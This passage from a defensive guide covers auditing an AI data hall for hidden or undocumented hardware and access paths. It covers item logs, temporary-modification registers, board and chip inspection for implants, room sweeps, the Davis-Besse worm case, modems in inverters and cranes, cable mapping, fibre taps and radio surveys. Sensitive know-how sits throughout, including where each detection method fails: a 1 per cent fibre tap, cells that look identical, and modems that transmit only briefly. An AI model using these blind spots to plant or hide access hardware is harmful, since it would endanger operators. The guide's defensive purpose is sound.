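The log should also record each item's parts and condition on arrival. In one IAEA example, a crew found after work on a generator that a nut was missing from a chain hoist. The search prolonged the shutdown, but the nut had already been missing when the hoist arrived. For a service laptop, the record would include its network adapters and any SIM card.

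Protective equipment can become a leftover. At one plant, a cover meant to keep debris out was left on a tank's vent, and the tank collapsed. The staff had training in foreign material but did not know the tank's design, so they didn't realise the cover wasn't part of it. In a data hall, engineers might similarly leave behind a cellular router they brought to regain access if an update cut them off. An inspector without the rack's parts list could easily mistake it for permanent equipment.

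Construction leaves things behind as well. The IAEA describes construction material left in the pipes of a plant's emergency spray system. Tests of the system had not revealed the blockage, which was found only when an unrelated event led to an inspection. Tests are even less likely to reveal a forgotten modem in a data centre, since it doesn't stop the cooling from working.

Today's log can't include something brought in three years ago, so the IAEA also recommends an "as-found" inspection immediately after opening a system. A technician who opens a pump cabinet for routine service could compare its contents with the parts list before starting work.

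### Temporary changes with an end date

Some items have to stay after the shift ends. The IAEA's guide to plant modifications treats anything installed for a limited period as a temporary modification, and requires the same controls as for a permanent one. Staff log each temporary modification, tag it distinctively and mark it on the drawings. Each has a time limit, and anyone who wants to extend it must justify the extension and set a new date. The plant manager gets a status report, typically every month.

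Under these rules, the example hall's overdue link from management switch M7 to a cooling switch would have had a tag showing its removal date and appeared in the manager's next report. The auditor could then check whether anyone had justified an extension.

The IAEA also wants plants to limit the number of temporary modifications, and to consider existing ones when they assess a new one. This is important for access paths. A temporary link from M7 to the cooling switch and a cellular router on that switch may each be acceptable alone, but together they could connect the management network to the outside. If different teams approve them in different weeks, neither team may notice this connection unless both changes are in the same register.

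An account can expire automatically, but someone has to unplug a cable. The register therefore needs to name a person responsible for removing each cable, preferably an employee who will still be there on its expiry date.

### An item log for one maintenance shift

Suppose a shift in the example hall runs from 20:00 to 04:00 on 12 May. Two technicians from the server maker replace four faulty network cards in rack 31 and remove two servers that the operator is retiring. A cooling technician tests a pump controller in the same row, using a cellular router to send readings to the office. One of the operator's employees, who does none of this work, keeps the log at the only entrance to the row.

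| Item | In | Out | Where it is at 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service laptop L-14 | 1 | 1 | With the server technicians |
| Network adapter for L-14 | 1 | 1 | With the server technicians |
| USB drives U-07 and U-08 | 2 | 1 | U-08 is missing |
| New network cards | 4 | 0 | In four servers, serial numbers recorded |
| Temporary switch T-3 | 1 | 0 | In rack 31, tagged for removal by 19 May |
| Cellular router C-2 | 1 | 1 | With the cooling technician |
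| Old network cards | 0 | 4 | In the secure store |
| Retired servers | 0 | 2 | In the secure store |
| Total | 10 | 10 | |

Six old parts left the row, five new ones stayed there and a USB drive disappeared. Because ten items came in and ten went out, a guard who compared only the totals would see nothing wrong. AORN's *A Better Way to Eliminate Retained Surgical Items*, from the American association of operating-room nurses, similarly recommends tracking every sponge that staff open, instead of counting the ones they remove.

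The log keeper should report the missing drive before the technicians go home, because the technicians know where they last used it. They check their bags first and then the servers they worked on. If they don't find it, the operator needs to search properly for hardware that the count missed. The operator also has to decide whether rack 31 can go back into service, as part of the wider clearance before start-up.

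Data centres could use Qantas's distinction between critical and non-critical areas. A drive lost in the break room need not stop work in the hall. If the drive may still be plugged into a server in rack 31, the rack should probably stay out of service until someone finds the drive or a named manager accepts the risk in writing. In both cases, the entry should stay open without an automatic three-month limit like the airline's, because the drive may still work after that.

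The other items need different follow-up. According to inspection guidance from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, one way to tell maintenance from a change is whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. If the new network cards are the same model as the old ones, replacing them is maintenance, and the operator only needs to update the serial numbers. Retiring two servers is a change, so the server count in the asset register should drop from 1,250 to 1,248. The temporary switch belongs in the register of temporary modifications.

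### Accounts and retired servers

A person at the door cannot see an account or a password, so these need separate lines in the log. If the server technicians receive a test account at 20:15, the log should record who opened it, which machines it can reach and when it expires. At the end of the shift, someone other than the technicians should confirm that the account no longer works. If the technicians changed a firewall setting to download software, that change needs a line too. For plant modifications, the IAEA's guide includes a similar final check that staff have removed or cancelled all the temporary connections, procedures and arrangements they used.

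A retired server's credentials can still work after the server has been removed. These usually include passwords, keys or certificates that other machines accept as proof of the server's identity. Both servers in the example are in the secure store and the physical log is correct, but if nobody has cancelled their credentials, anyone who gets hold of one of the servers may be able to use them to enter the cluster. The operator should therefore cancel a server's credentials before it leaves the row, and keep its entry open until somebody has confirmed the cancellation and dealt with the storage drives.

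An administrator may also make the opposite mistake and mark a server as retired in the register while it is still in the rack, switched on and connected. The server then stops appearing on the lists that people use for updates and password changes. To check for this, an auditor can ask the operator for proof that each server marked as retired in the past year has left the hall and that its credentials no longer work.

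## Searching servers and rooms for hardware that is not on the record

A log of what people carry through the door doesn't cover a part that was already inside a server on delivery, or a device that a builder left above the ceiling before the hall opened. An auditor has to search the equipment and the rooms to find these. Quick methods take minutes per server and find separate devices, while slower ones can take weeks per chip and still miss some changes. How much a site should spend on searching depends partly on how often people hide hardware in servers.

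### Evidence that it happens

The best-known and most disputed claim came from Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) retells the story in detail. According to Bloomberg, the boards reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple. The chips reportedly looked like signal conditioning couplers, which are common small parts, and connected to the management controller. Some were said to be thin enough to fit between the board's fibreglass layers.

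Bloomberg's story relied on 17 anonymous sources, and Bloomberg did not produce an altered board for outsiders to examine. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story, and according to BINUS University's *Three Ways to Hack a Printed Circuit Board* (2020), the US Department of Homeland Security refuted it too. Mehta and colleagues largely treat the story as fact, but they take it from Bloomberg and add no evidence of their own.

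Bunnie Huang, a hardware expert who has overseen electronics manufacturing, doubted Bloomberg's story for a technical reason. Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019) reports his argument that an implant can look exactly like a normal component, so it would be odd for such cunning spies to use one that people could recognise. This also means that auditors might miss a real implant because it looks like an ordinary part.

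The Supermicro claim therefore remains unproven, and an auditor shouldn't use it to estimate how common altered boards are. Related problems are better documented. BINUS University counts more than a dozen documented attacks of the same general type. Mehta and colleagues also describe a man convicted in 2010 over cloned Cisco network modules meant for US Marine Corps networks in Iraq. A cloned module may not contain anything malicious, but the case shows that parts of unknown origin can enter even a military supply chain. An AI hall uses thousands of similar plug-in modules.

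In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced AI chips, to find out whether anyone was diverting them to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 shipment with trackers inside the servers as well. Reuters's sources, like Bloomberg's, were anonymous. The Reuters claim is easier to believe, though, because anyone with access to a crate can hide a battery-powered tracker in it, whereas adding a chip to a motherboard means interfering with a factory.

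A tracker of this kind may have no connection to the server's data, but it is still an unrecorded radio inside the hall, and an auditor can't tell from the outside what else it does. An auditor who finds one should photograph it, keep the server off the network and let the operator's lawyers decide whether to remove it, since it may belong to the police.

### Checks that leave the case closed

The quickest check is to compare the ports, labels, screws and cover plates on the outside of each server with those of a trusted sample, a unit of the same model that the auditor has good reason to think nobody has altered. This fits into the five minutes per server already assumed for the walkdown. It can reveal an adapter plugged into a spare port or a network card from the wrong maker, but not anything hidden inside the case.

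Weighing a server can reveal a larger object hidden inside. Suppose a server should weigh 130 kilograms, and genuine units differ by up to 200 grams because the factory used fans from two suppliers. A tracker the size of a smartphone weighs about 200 grams, so it might just stand out, but an extra one-gram chip would not. Weighing works better on small items, such as a plug-in network module or a power adapter, because a few extra grams are a larger share of the total. Servers are also much easier to weigh on the delivery dock than once they are bolted into a rack.

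A running server's management controller and operating system can usually report the model and serial number of each drive, memory module, accelerator and network card. A script can collect these reports from all 1,250 servers in the example hall within about an hour, and the auditor compares them with the hardware bill of materials. If the USB drive that disappeared during the maintenance shift were still plugged into a server in rack 31, it would probably appear in that server's report.

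A server's list of its hardware leaves out anything that doesn't identify itself to the server, such as a tracker with its own battery or a device that only draws power. The list also depends on the software that compiles it. Someone who controls the management controller could remove an entry, so an auditor who distrusts the controller also needs signed firmware statements.

### Opening the case

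To see the boards, technicians have to shut the server down, slide it out and lift off the cover. If this takes two people half an hour per server, checking all 1,250 would take them 625 hours, or about 78 working days. The lost computing would equal only half an hour of the whole hall's capacity, but stopping one server can interrupt a job that runs on many. The crew could also leave something behind each time they open a server, so they need the same item log as for any other maintenance.

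The auditor photographs both sides of each accessible board and compares the photos with those of the sample. Software can do most of the comparing. Mehta and colleagues prefer this to inspection by eye, which is slow and error-prone, and estimate that the price of an automated system starts at about $12,000. Their survey also lists how long each technique takes per image.

A camera can photograph a board in seconds, but it has trouble with anything smaller than the board's printed text. An optical microscope shows individual pins and scratches, but each image takes minutes and covers so little of a large board that software has to stitch many together, which can create false differences. Structured light, a pattern projected onto the board, gives a height map of the whole surface in minutes. The map could reveal a part where the sample has none, but it can't show part numbers. A thermal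 camera records heat while the board runs and can show a short circuit or a rerouted connection. None of these methods would reliably show a chip between the board's layers.

X-rays can show a board's inner layers, but each image takes hours and has only one colour channel, so it can show a part's shape without identifying the part. Edges between dense and light materials also produce artefacts, which is a problem on a server board covered in metal. At three hours each, X-raying one board from every server would take one machine 156 days. X-rays make more sense for a few boards, especially any that a quicker check has already flagged.

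Genuine boards also differ from one another, and each change of supplier or board revision produces a mismatch that someone has to explain. An auditor should photograph an example of every approved revision before starting. Otherwise staff may get used to dismissing differences and could overlook an added part.

### Electrical tests

Electrical tests measure what a board does, so they can reveal changes that are hard to see. Mehta and colleagues compare four tests that manufacturers already use to find faults.

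| Test | How it works | What it misses | Price from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-circuit | Probes measure resistance and similar quantities at points on the finished board | Additions that don't change those points | $20,000 |
| Functional | Equipment supplies normal inputs and measures the outputs | Additions that leave the tested functions alone | $50,000 |
| Boundary scan | A test port on the board checks the connections between chips | Additions that don't change the tested connections | $119 |
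| Bare-board | A meter checks the wiring before assembly | Everything added during assembly | $2,000 |

All four were designed to find accidental faults. A board with a deliberately added part can pass them, because whoever added it would want the board to keep working normally.

Another approach is to measure the impedance of the board's power supply network, which is roughly how strongly it resists current at different frequencies. Adding or changing a part alters the impedance even if the board's functions stay the same. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines whether this could work without a trusted sample to compare against. A major difficulty is that manufacturing leaves slight differences between genuine boards, and the effect of a small alteration may be no larger than these.

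*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to microcontrollers, small processors that control other equipment. The team recorded the power a chip drew while encrypting data, and trained a machine-learning model only on recordings of unaltered firmware. The model scores new recordings by how unusual they look, and the user sets the alarm threshold so that between 1 and 5 per cent of good devices trigger it.

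Suppose an auditor in a large hall could test one controller in each of the 1,250 servers, and a single controller was altered. Even if the test always detected it, a 1 per cent false-positive rate would mean flagging about 12 good controllers too, and a 5 per cent rate about 62. Every flagged chip would then need a slower examination, which is still far better than examining all 1,250 that way. Thummala and colleagues intend the method for this kind of screening.

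The test can reveal only changes that affect power use during the measured task. In the experiment, one altered firmware did extra work only when the input began with a particular byte. With random inputs, that would happen in about one run in 256, so a few measurements would probably miss it. Another alteration added a hidden command that the encryption task never used. The researchers included it as a case their method should not detect.

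This method would be hard to use in a data hall today. The experiment used one type of chip on a laboratory board built for such measurements, whereas a server's controller shares its board with many other parts. A new firmware version may also require fresh recordings from controllers the auditor already trusts.

### Inside the chip

Board inspection does not examine the circuits inside each chip. To check those, a laboratory removes the chip's package, grinds or etches away material, then photographs what is left with an electron microscope. This process destroys the chip. Thummala and colleagues say that such forensic methods and three-dimensional X-ray imaging take days to weeks per device.

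X-ray imaging of chips is getting faster. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that imaged the wiring and logic layers of a circuit in just over 10 hours. An earlier scan of the same circuit took 210 hours. Under two hours of data gave nearly the same result. These figures cover only data collection, and the circuit was a demonstration sample, so they don't show that anyone could scan a whole accelerator that quickly.

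Even a good image may not settle the question. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an inspector could tell from electron-microscope images if someone had replaced one standard cell in a chip with another before manufacture. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, and designers build chips from them. The study used images of four such chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

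They compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. The similarity score of two cells is the number of vias that line up divided by the total number of vias, so a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. In one pair, 12 of 16 vias lined up, for a score of 0.75.

Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, with average scores of 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. But the 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with a score of 1 even though the cells did different things, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. Often the two cells gave opposite outputs.

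Inspection largely failed for pairs with identical patterns, and results for other pairs varied. On the 90-nanometre chip, the new method missed almost no swaps outside the most similar pair. On the 65-nanometre chip, it missed roughly 20 per cent of swaps or fewer for eight of the ten most similar pairs, but about half for the other two. These cases were deliberately difficult. When Dorschel and colleagues tried their method on the original 2023 test set, it found every swapped cell.

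In design files for a simple open-source processor, the researchers swapped only two cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre version. Each change made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the altered chips.

More sensitive microscopy might distinguish some of these cells by the chemical treatment of the silicon, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. Avoiding the easily confused pairs during design is cheaper, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed. An auditor can ask the chip's maker whether it has done so. Accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nanometres. Four chips are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that newer ones will be easier to inspect.

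Destroying a few chips to inspect them also reveals little about the others if somebody altered only part of a batch, a possibility raised in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022). The result depends on both how many units auditors examine and how well each examination works.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, combines several of these methods. It calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and suggests techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It sets no minimum detection rate for these inspections, so two sites could both comply while doing very different amounts of work. The draft also calls for operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance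 to confirm that a chip rejects unsigned code. These tests would detect a protection that doesn't work, whatever the reason, but not an alteration that leaves all the tested protections working.

### What a match with a trusted sample proves

Most of these methods compare a server with something the auditor already trusts. Chip researchers call such a reference "golden". *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines a golden chip as one known to work as specified and to contain no malicious changes. If a server matches its golden sample, it is tempting to conclude that the server is clean. That conclusion needs five premises:

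1. The sample contains no hidden hardware.
2. The sample and the server are the same version.
3. The comparison covers every place where hidden hardware could be.
4. Hidden hardware would cause a difference large enough to notice.
5. Nobody has changed the server since the comparison.

The second premise is fairly easy to check with an accurate record, and a mistake there mostly causes false alarms. The last premise depends on seals and on who has had access since. The other three are harder to check.

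Suppose someone has replaced a server's management controller with a chip that has an extra piece of silicon inside the same package. The package has the right shape and markings, and the server reports the expected model number. Photographs of the board also match, because the camera can't see inside the package. An X-ray might show the extra silicon.

If the change is a swap between two cells that look identical under the microscope, the images will still match even when the inspector examines the right place. The fourth premise is then false, and examining more chips in the same way would not help.

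Comparing servers with a golden sample works only if nobody has tampered with the sample. If the operator takes its sample from the same delivery as the other servers, and somebody altered the whole delivery, every server will match. A replacement server from a clean batch would then look suspicious. It is therefore better to buy the sample separately, from a different distributor and production run, and to keep it locked away. If the chip factory is untrustworthy, no chip it produces can serve as a golden sample. In that case, it is better to have a laboratory compare images of the chip with the maker's design files, which can reveal most swapped cells, but not swaps between cells that look identical.

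Auditors can also compare the servers with one another. If 20 of the 1,250 boards have an extra component, they will differ from the other 1,230, even if the auditor has no trusted sample. The comparison reveals nothing if all 1,250 have it. Altering only a few units makes the change less likely to turn up in a small sample but easier to find by comparing every board. Photographing all the boards is slow, but it can therefore expose changes that destroying a few chips for inspection is likely to miss.

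A match is still worth recording, provided the auditor says what matched. For example, another auditor could check the statement "Photographs of both sides of 40 main boards show no added parts compared with a separately purchased board", but writing "The servers are clean" would overstate the result.

### Searching the room

Governments and companies search for listening devices and other hidden electronics, a practice called technical surveillance countermeasures. A search team usually inspects the space physically and uses instruments, including some that survey radio signals. These instruments were developed largely for offices and meeting rooms, and they are much harder to use in a data hall.

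A physical search takes the longest and relies least on equipment. The team divides the room into small areas, then lifts floor panels and ceiling tiles, looks along cable trays, and removes the covers of sockets and junction boxes. The team needs the drawings to tell which boxes belong there. The best time to search is after construction and before the racks arrive. In a running hall, authorised staff have to open the energised cabinets, including the one that holds the cooling contractor's modem. A physical search would not find a device inside a solid wall, or one that looks like an ordinary power adapter.

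Thermal cameras can help because a working device gives off heat. A modem using ten watts may leave a warm patch on a thin panel or ceiling tile. Next to a rack that uses 225 kilowatts, it adds less than 0.005 per cent to the heat, and hot air from the servers will hide it. Thermal cameras are therefore more useful in corridors, offices and storerooms, or on a cabinet that should be empty. They can miss a battery-powered device that switches on for a few seconds a day.

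A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are switched off. It transmits a radio signal at one frequency and checks for a response at two and three times that frequency. Semiconductors produce this response whether or not they have power. Rusty metal and loose metal joints do too, but their response is usually stronger at three times the original frequency, whereas that of semiconductors is stronger at twice. The operator moves the detector slowly over a surface at close range and investigates any response.

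A nonlinear junction detector responds almost everywhere in a data hall, because every server, switch, power strip and door sensor contains semiconductors. Auditors can't use it to tell an extra device inside a rack from the thousands of chips around it, even with the servers turned off. In an office wall, a single response may be enough to justify opening the plaster.

The detector is still useful where there should be no electronics. An auditor could use it on walls and ceilings before the equipment arrives, and later on furniture or on an emptied rack moved well away from the others. The auditor could also check the packaging from new servers. Foam and cardboard contain no semiconductors, so if a crate triggers the detector after the team has removed the servers and any electronic shipping labels, there is reason to cut it open.

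## Undocumented cables, radios and service lines

A search for hidden hardware will not reveal a route into a system if the route uses only ordinary equipment. In January 2003, for example, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) bypassed the firewall at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, through a consultant's data line.

### Davis-Besse, January 2003

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a firewall between its corporate network and the outside. The firewall blocked the kind of traffic that the worm, called Slammer, used to spread (NRC, 2003). But a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a T1 line (a leased data connection) that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company and travelled down the line into the corporate network. It then spread to the plant network, apparently because no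 firewall separated the two.

The plant's computers began to slow down on the morning of 25 January, and eventually the worm produced so much traffic that they could no longer communicate with one another. At 16:50 the plant lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which operators use to monitor pressure and temperature during an accident, and did not get it back for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 17:13 it also lost the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm existed only in memory, so shutting down the infected server removed it. Staff then installed a Microsoft patch that had been available since July 2002 and reconnected the server.

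The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, according to CBS News. OODA Loop (2003) reported that the safety display also had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect. The regulator found no violation of its requirements, and it did not consider the event significant because the plant's control and protection functions kept working. But Edward Markey, a member of Congress, wrote in a letter in the NRC's files that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants".

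In February 2002, the regulator had issued a security order warning plants, including FirstEnergy's, about outside connections that bypass their network protection. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done, and plant staff still believed that the firewall protected their network. An auditor should therefore ask to see the list of outside connections, because people who say the matter has been dealt with may be sincerely mistaken.

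After the infection, FirstEnergy required its network staff to document all external connections. It also installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, which would limit the damage if someone missed a line again.

### The rules that followed

A binding US rule on cyber security at nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from March 2009, according to a timeline by Sandia National Laboratories (2026). The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR), requires each plant to analyse its computers and networks and identify those it must protect, including support systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. The plant must also evaluate changes to these systems before making them, and keep outdated versions of its records for at least three years. An auditor can use these old versions to find when a connection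 disappeared from a drawing.

The industry calls the systems on this list critical digital assets. Two documents explain how to compile the list: NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), which is the regulator's revised RG 5.71, and NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry template also known as NEI 08-09. Under a draft of the revised guide, the plant first authorises the assessment, then forms a team, identifies and documents the assets, and checks their actual configurations.

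In the last step, the team does a walkdown that follows connections as well as equipment. The team traces each communication cable from the asset to where it ends, and investigates any connection missing from the documents. If a cable disappears into a wall, the team can test it electrically. Glantz, Bass and colleagues, who developed a self-assessment method for the regulator, also tell plants to examine all of an asset's connections to other digital assets.

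The draft guide notes that an earlier industry document wrongly excluded the computers of the plant's own security programme from the list. The earlier document's wording could also have led readers to leave out digital test and maintenance equipment. In a data hall, the equivalent mistakes would be to omit the cameras and the service laptops.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks only a sample of each nuclear plant's critical systems. Under its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity*, in force since January 2026, two inspectors and a specialist spend a week at each site every three years and examine three systems. The inspection takes about 70 hours, or about 45 if the plant has passed a realistic test of its defences. Plants can choose to report how many undocumented or unapproved configuration changes they have found.

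Inspectors may exclude the assets whose compromise would do the least harm from their sample. That is a sensible use of 70 hours, but a worm can enter through an unimportant server and spread, so the site needs a complete map of its own connections, whatever the inspectors sample.

### Radios in inverters and modems on cranes

More recent disputes concern radios and modems that came with equipment. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. In May 2025, Reuters reported, in a story republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take such equipment apart had found communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters that the product documents did not list. One of Reuters's two unnamed sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios.

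The sources said the devices could let someone bypass a firewall, with potentially catastrophic consequences for the grid. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called the distortion of China's achievements. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

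The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Two had communications that differed from the official documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional and not malicious, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Groom of Reuters, who also saw the unpublished report, quotes its finding of "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions in the inverters examined. This considerably weakens the original claim, but it doesn't settle the claim about batteries, and 30 inverters are too few to rule out rare hidden devices.

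The allegation has nevertheless remained in use. In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, barred new foreign-made inverters from receiving the authorisation they need for sale. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the government's reason was the risk that foreign actors could use remote connectivity features to disrupt the grid or steal data. An inverter's manual can openly describe such features. But the Republican Study Committee, a group of lawmakers who had called for the restrictions, linked the decision to hidden devices that Reuters had reported. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* notes that the decision came months after the Department of Energy had found no malicious equipment.

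The department's report explains how a device can differ from its documents without anyone intending to deceive. "As built" documents often list only the communication features that somebody has activated, so they can omit an inverter's radio because the installer didn't turn it on. The department advises owners to check which communication protocols a device supports and disable those they don't need. Data centres also have inverters, in their battery systems and uninterruptible power supplies.

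There is little doubt, however, that the port cranes contained modems. A September 2024 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives said that cranes made by the Chinese company ZPMC carried cellular modems that American ports had neither requested nor included in their contracts. As The Record noted, the report said the modems were intended to collect usage data and called them a significant backdoor vulnerability, but did not specify exactly what kind they were.

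ZPMC denied installing the modems, according to The Watch (2024), a US military magazine. Under the contracts, other companies' components were often sent to ZPMC for installation, so it may be hard to establish who ordered a particular modem. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach resulting from Chinese cranes, which make up about 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes in US ports.

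An auditor doesn't have to resolve any of these accusations. If a cooling unit in the example hall contains a modem that isn't in the reference record, the operator should disconnect it until someone explains who installed it, who pays for it and where its data goes. A harmless explanation changes how the operator treats the supplier, but an unmonitored modem is still a residual access path.

### Tracing cables by hand and by message

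The most direct way to check a cable is to follow it from one end to the other. One person reads the label at a port, another finds the far end, and they check both against the port map. If the cable runs through a thick bundle, they can unplug it and attach a tone generator, which puts a signal on the wires that a handheld probe detects further along. For optical fibre, they can shine a bright red light into one end and look for it at the other.

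At five minutes per cable, checking all 13,750 server ports in the example hall this way would take two people about 143 working days. Unplugging cables can also stop a training job, and somebody may put one back in the wrong socket.

Switches can identify most connections without anyone touching a cable. Many network devices send a short message out of each port, typically every 30 seconds, giving the device's name and the port number. The usual standard is the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Switches normally don't forward these messages, so a message that arrives at a port describes the device at the other end of the cable. A script can collect the latest messages from every switch and combine them into a map of the network in minutes.

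Accelerator fabrics that use InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, are even easier to map. A central program called the subnet manager has to find each device and give it an address before the device can exchange normal traffic. Its list therefore covers all the working connections in the fabric, but not the general or management networks.

The map shows only what devices report about themselves. These messages are usually unsigned, so a device with the wrong name appears on the map under that name. Simple devices may send no messages, and an administrator may have turned messages off on some ports. Someone therefore has to inspect in person any port that has a live link but no message. If 2 per cent of the 13,750 ports are in this state, two people can trace the 275 cables in about three days.

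The few connections that matter most, such as the outside links and the cables to the storage that holds the model weights, are worth tracing by hand even if the message matches.

### Comparing the map with the plan

Suppose an auditor examines management switch M7 in the example hall on 15 May. The switch has 48 ports, and the hall's management controllers send neighbour messages. The table compares seven of the ports with the port map.

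| Port on M7 | Planned connection | What the switch reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Rack 31, server 4 | Rack 31, server 4 | Match |
| 13 | Rack 31, server 5 | Rack 31, server 6 | Crossed with port 14 |
| 14 | Rack 31, server 6 | Rack 31, server 5 | Crossed with port 13 |
| 20 | Power strip in rack 31 | Live link, no message | Trace by hand |
| 41 | Nothing | A cooling-control switch | Undocumented connection |
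| 44 | Nothing | Live link, no message, three hardware addresses | Trace by hand |
| 46 | Nothing | No link | Look at the socket |

The crossed cables on ports 13 and 14 don't give anyone new access, since both belong on the management network. But if an administrator turned off port 13 in an emergency to isolate server 5, server 6 would lose its management connection and server 5 would keep its own.

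The auditor follows the cable from port 20 to the power strip shown in the plan and finds that the connection is harmless. The strip is too simple to send neighbour messages.

The cable on port 41 joins two networks that should be separate. If it is the temporary link that was due for removal by 6 March, it is ten weeks overdue. The auditor should still trace it to its far end, because a second, undocumented cable to the cooling controls could easily be mistaken for the temporary link.

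Port 44 has three hardware addresses on one cable, which suggests that the cable leads to another switch. The auditor finds T-3, the server technicians' temporary switch, which may stay in rack 31 until 19 May. Its tag doesn't list what is plugged into it, so the auditor has to identify all three devices.

Port 46 has no link, which could mean that the socket is empty or that a cable runs from it to a device that is switched off, such as a contractor's laptop dock. The software can't distinguish between the two, but a person can by glancing at the socket.

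### Measuring the light in a fibre

A tap copies the traffic on a cable. An optical tap diverts some of the light from a fibre and lets the rest continue, so the devices at both ends still report each other as neighbours. Network engineers install some taps for legitimate monitoring, and an auditor should expect to find those on the drawings.

A tap on a fibre can show up as lost light. Loss in decibels (dB) is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of input power divided by output power. A tap that diverts 10 per cent of the light adds 10 × log₁₀(1/0.9), or about 0.46 dB, and one that diverts 1 per cent adds about 0.04 dB. Unplugging a connector and putting it back can change the loss by a few tenths of a decibel, especially if dust gets in. A 10 per cent tap is therefore about as noticeable as a slightly dirty connector, and a 1 per cent tap is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

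The optical modules in many switches measure the light they receive. Their readings can be off by a decibel or more, so the auditor should compare each module with its own past readings and look for a sudden, lasting change. The best time to record the baseline is just after installation, once somebody has traced the fibre by hand, because the baseline would include the effect of any tap already there.

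After a suspicious change, a technician can use an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends pulses of light down the fibre and times the reflections to estimate the distance to each connector, splice or sharp bend. It works better on a long fibre between buildings than on a three-metre cable inside a rack, where the reflections from the two ends overlap. Many of the shortest cables are copper, so these optical tests don't apply to them.

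Encrypting traffic between the two ends of a fibre protects it even if nobody finds a tap, because the tapped data is useless without the key. An auditor with limited time should therefore begin with fibres that leave the locked hall and carry unencrypted traffic.

### Radio surveys and telephone bills

If the cooling contractor's forgotten modem connects only to the pump controller, none of the tests so far would detect it. A radio survey can detect its transmissions. A surveyor walks through the building with a receiver that displays signals across a range of frequencies, including those for mobile phones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and uses a directional antenna to locate the source of any unexpected signal.

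Phones are the main source of unwanted signals, so everyone entering the hall should leave theirs outside. Signals also come in from the street, and it helps to measure these beforehand. Steel cabinets block much of a modem's signal, so the surveyor should repeat the measurement with the doors open where authorised staff can open them.

The bigger difficulty is that the modem may not transmit while the surveyor is within range. If it transmits for five seconds once an hour and the surveyor is within range for two minutes, the chance of an overlap is 125 seconds out of 3,600, or about 3.5 per cent. A receiver left in the same place for a day would be running during 24 transmissions. Operators of sensitive halls could install receivers permanently, which would also detect a modem brought in after the survey. No receiver will detect a radio that is switched off, so the survey doesn't replace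 a look inside the cabinet.

An auditor can also find forgotten lines in the accounts, because somebody usually pays for them every month. The auditor asks the finance department for a list of the past year's payments to telephone and network companies, and matches each line or SIM card to an entry in the reference record. An unexplained charge of a few pounds a month may be for an old alarm line or a modem.

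The operator's bills may not cover every connection at the site, because a contractor or, in a shared building, the landlord may pay for its own line or modem. The auditor should ask contractors and the landlord to list the lines and SIM cards they pay for at the site, and ask the network companies which circuits end at the address. It also makes sense to visit the room where outside cables enter the building and account for each one, because a converted building may have old lines that the network company stopped billing for but didn't remove.

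### Cooling, power, cameras and remote maintenance

Facility systems need these checks more than servers do, because their suppliers often provide remote support and computing staff may never open their cabinets.

| System | Connections to look for | What to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Building controls, Wi-Fi, cellular modem, maker's support line | Whether the support line works between visits |
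| Uninterruptible power supplies and batteries | Network card, built-in radio, maker's monitoring service | Which radios the model contains, and whether they are off |
| Cameras and door controllers | Recorder, cloud service, guards' phones | Whether they share switches with the management network |
| Fire alarm panel | Telephone or cellular line to an alarm centre | Whether that line can reach anything else |

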